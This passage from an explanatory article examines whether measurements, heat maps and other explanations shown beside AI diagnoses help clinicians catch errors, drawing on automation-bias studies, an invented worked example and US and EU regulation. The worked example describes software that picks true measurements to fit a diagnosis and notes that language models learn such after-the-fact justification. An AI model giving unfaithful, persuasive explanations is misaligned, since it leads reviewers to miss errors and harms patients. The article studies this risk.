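With the biased model, the heat maps recovered 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). They may have helped modestly, but most of the harm remained. If clinicians had read "age over 80: pneumonia likely" on the screen instead of seeing bone highlighted, more of them might have objected, but the trial didn't test that.

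Other studies of heat maps have found similar results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw a heat map, but the further gain from the heat map was not significant.

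Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, tried a different display, on a task where clinicians do have standard measurements. They asked ten clinicians to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. Doctors usually do this by measuring the fetus, but the software compared parts of the image with images of known age, and showed both with heat maps. The clinicians' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when they saw the software's estimate, and to 14.3 when they also saw the explanations. The further drop with explanations was not statistically significant, and some clinicians did worse with explanations than without. Some found the display confusing, and Nicolson and colleagues suggest that it didn't match how the participants judged age themselves.

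The form of an explanation seems to matter. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) summarises a radiography study by Prinster and colleagues, in which radiologists were more accurate when explanations pointed to features of the individual image than when they compared it with typical examples. With image-specific explanations, the radiologists were also more willing to accept the AI's advice, which helps only if the advice is right.

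### How strongly a wrong answer influences readers

Seeing a wrong diagnosis from an AI can greatly reduce clinicians' accuracy, and a measurement shown beside it would have to overcome that effect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers. The suggestions came without supporting measurements, so the experiment doesn't test whether measurements would reduce this effect.

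Marking the suspected finding on the image doesn't keep every reader from accepting the AI's mistakes. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in the brain's arteries, with and without AI marks. Where the AI had marked a harmless variation as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 23% of readings, compared with 63% without the mark. Very experienced readers did so in 63% of readings with or without the mark. Each experience group had only three readers, but the result makes sense because a mark shows readers where to look, and only some of them can recognize a harmless variation there.

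Studies disagree on whether explanations help experienced or inexperienced clinicians more. In the 2024 melanoma study, clinicians with more experience of the technique gained slightly more from the named features, but the follow-up found no such relationship. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* cites a study by Gaube and colleagues in which less experienced clinicians gained most from explanations. The results may differ because explanations can both help novices check the software's answer and persuade them to accept it. Both effects raise accuracy when the software is usually right.

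Clinicians' opinions don't reliably show whether they are checking. Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, surveyed 33 physicians, who preferred a box around the finding with a written report to every other form of explanation. Across all the forms tested, half of the participants trusted false diagnoses.

Software can also withhold an output it considers unreliable, as X-Ragent does with an impossible cardiothoracic ratio. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this idea on 259 clinicians who were deciding how to treat acute respiratory failure. Inaccurate predictions made their decisions worse, and withholding those predictions partly reversed this. But clinicians then left more patients who needed treatment untreated, perhaps because they took the missing prediction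 as reassurance. A missing measurement might have a similar effect unless the screen explains why it is missing.

### Review time and the missing experiment

Few studies record how long checking takes, and those that do rarely report separate times for right and wrong outputs. In the fetal-age study, the time per image was 17.2 seconds without explanations and 19.6 seconds with them, which was not a significant difference. In *From routine full-spine radiographs to decision-oriented Risser stratification*, three surgeons judged how far a patient's skeleton had matured on 50 X-rays. AI help cut their time per film from 35–43 seconds to 25–32 seconds, and all three became at least slightly more accurate. Those totals don't show whether the surgeons saved time by measuring faster or by checking less for the software's mistakes.

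A direct test of the claim would randomly assign clinicians to see either a diagnosis alone or the same diagnosis with its measurements. It would include a known number of wrong outputs, some with wrong measurements and some with correct ones, and record which outputs the clinicians rejected and how long they took. None of the studies above did this. Hashim and colleagues searched the literature up to June 2026 for randomised comparisons of dental readers with and without AI and found none. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, reports no known experiment that has given them deliberately wrong suggestions during live scanning.

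In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, researchers shuffled the reasons given for each recommended insulin dose so that they no longer made sense, and didn't tell the clinicians. If clinicians accept a dose just as readily with nonsensical reasons, they can't be using the reasons to check it. The same test would work for an ECG. Researchers could print a PR interval of 220 ms beside a trace that plainly shows 160 ms, and count how many reviewers notice.

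### A worked example

Suppose software produces 100 wrong diagnoses. In 60 of them the displayed measurement is wrong too, and in the other 40 it is correct but the diagnosis is still wrong, because the criterion was unsound or the software missed something else. Reviewers catch 70% of the errors with a wrong measurement and 10% of those with a correct one. All the figures in this example are invented. The number caught is

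60 × 0.7 + 40 × 0.1 = 42 + 4 = 46.

Of the 54 errors that reviewers miss, 36 appear beside a correct measurement, so measuring more carefully would do little to help reviewers catch them.

Now suppose the display is plausible but unfaithful. A separate network makes the diagnosis, and the software then picks a true measurement that seems to support it. Of the 100 wrong diagnoses, 80 now come with a correct measurement. Alternatively, the measurements are wrong as often as before, but the text presenting them is so fluent that reviewers check fewer of them and catch only 40% of the wrong measurements.

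| Display | Caught with a wrong measurement | Caught with a correct measurement | Total caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 42 of 60 | 4 of 40 | 46 |
| True measurements chosen to fit the diagnosis | 14 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 22 |
| Convincing text that discourages checking | 24 of 60 | 4 of 40 | 28 |

The measurements in the second row are more accurate than those in the first, but reviewers catch fewer than half as many errors. An unfaithful display doesn't always have this effect, because an independently measured interval can contradict the diagnosis and reveal the error. Reviewers miss more errors when the measurement is chosen or written to agree with the diagnosis, which language models learn to do from explanations written after the answer was known.

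Catching 46 of the 100 errors is an improvement if reviewers would have caught 30 from the diagnosis alone, but if they would have caught 50, the measurements do harm by reassuring them. The result also depends on how many correct diagnoses reviewers overturn. Suppose the 100 errors occur among 1,000 outputs, and reviewers wrongly reject 5% of the 900 correct ones, perhaps because their own reading of a borderline interval falls on the other side of the limit. They would then reject 45 correct diagnoses while catching 46 wrong ones. If each check takes 30 seconds, the 1,000 checks take more than eight hours, or about 11 minutes for each error caught.

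### What the law requires

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition closely resembles the claim about measurements: a health professional must be able to independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. Another is that the software doesn't acquire, process or analyse a medical image or a signal such as an ECG.

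The second condition excludes nearly every system that takes its own measurements. Software that finds the P wave on a trace is a medical device because it takes in the trace itself, even if it draws every mark and a clinician can check the result in seconds. A program that received only a PR interval that a doctor typed in, and applied the 200 ms rule, might qualify for the exemption.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, issued its guidance on these conditions in 2022 and revised it in January 2026. The revision keeps the exclusion of images and signals because it is part of the statute. Malcom and Smith say the agency asks developers to make a model's logic transparent or explainable so that clinicians can review it. The 2022 version treated software for time-critical decisions as failing the test, because a professional would be unlikely to have time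 to review the basis of the recommendation.

The European Union's AI Act classes AI in a medical device as high-risk if the device needs approval from an outside assessment body, as most diagnostic software does. Developers must design such systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, override it and stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it. Hospitals must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act doesn't prescribe a particular form of explanation, so a developer could try to meet these duties with measurements, named features or something else.

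As adopted in 2024, the Act applies these duties to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 August 2028 at the latest.
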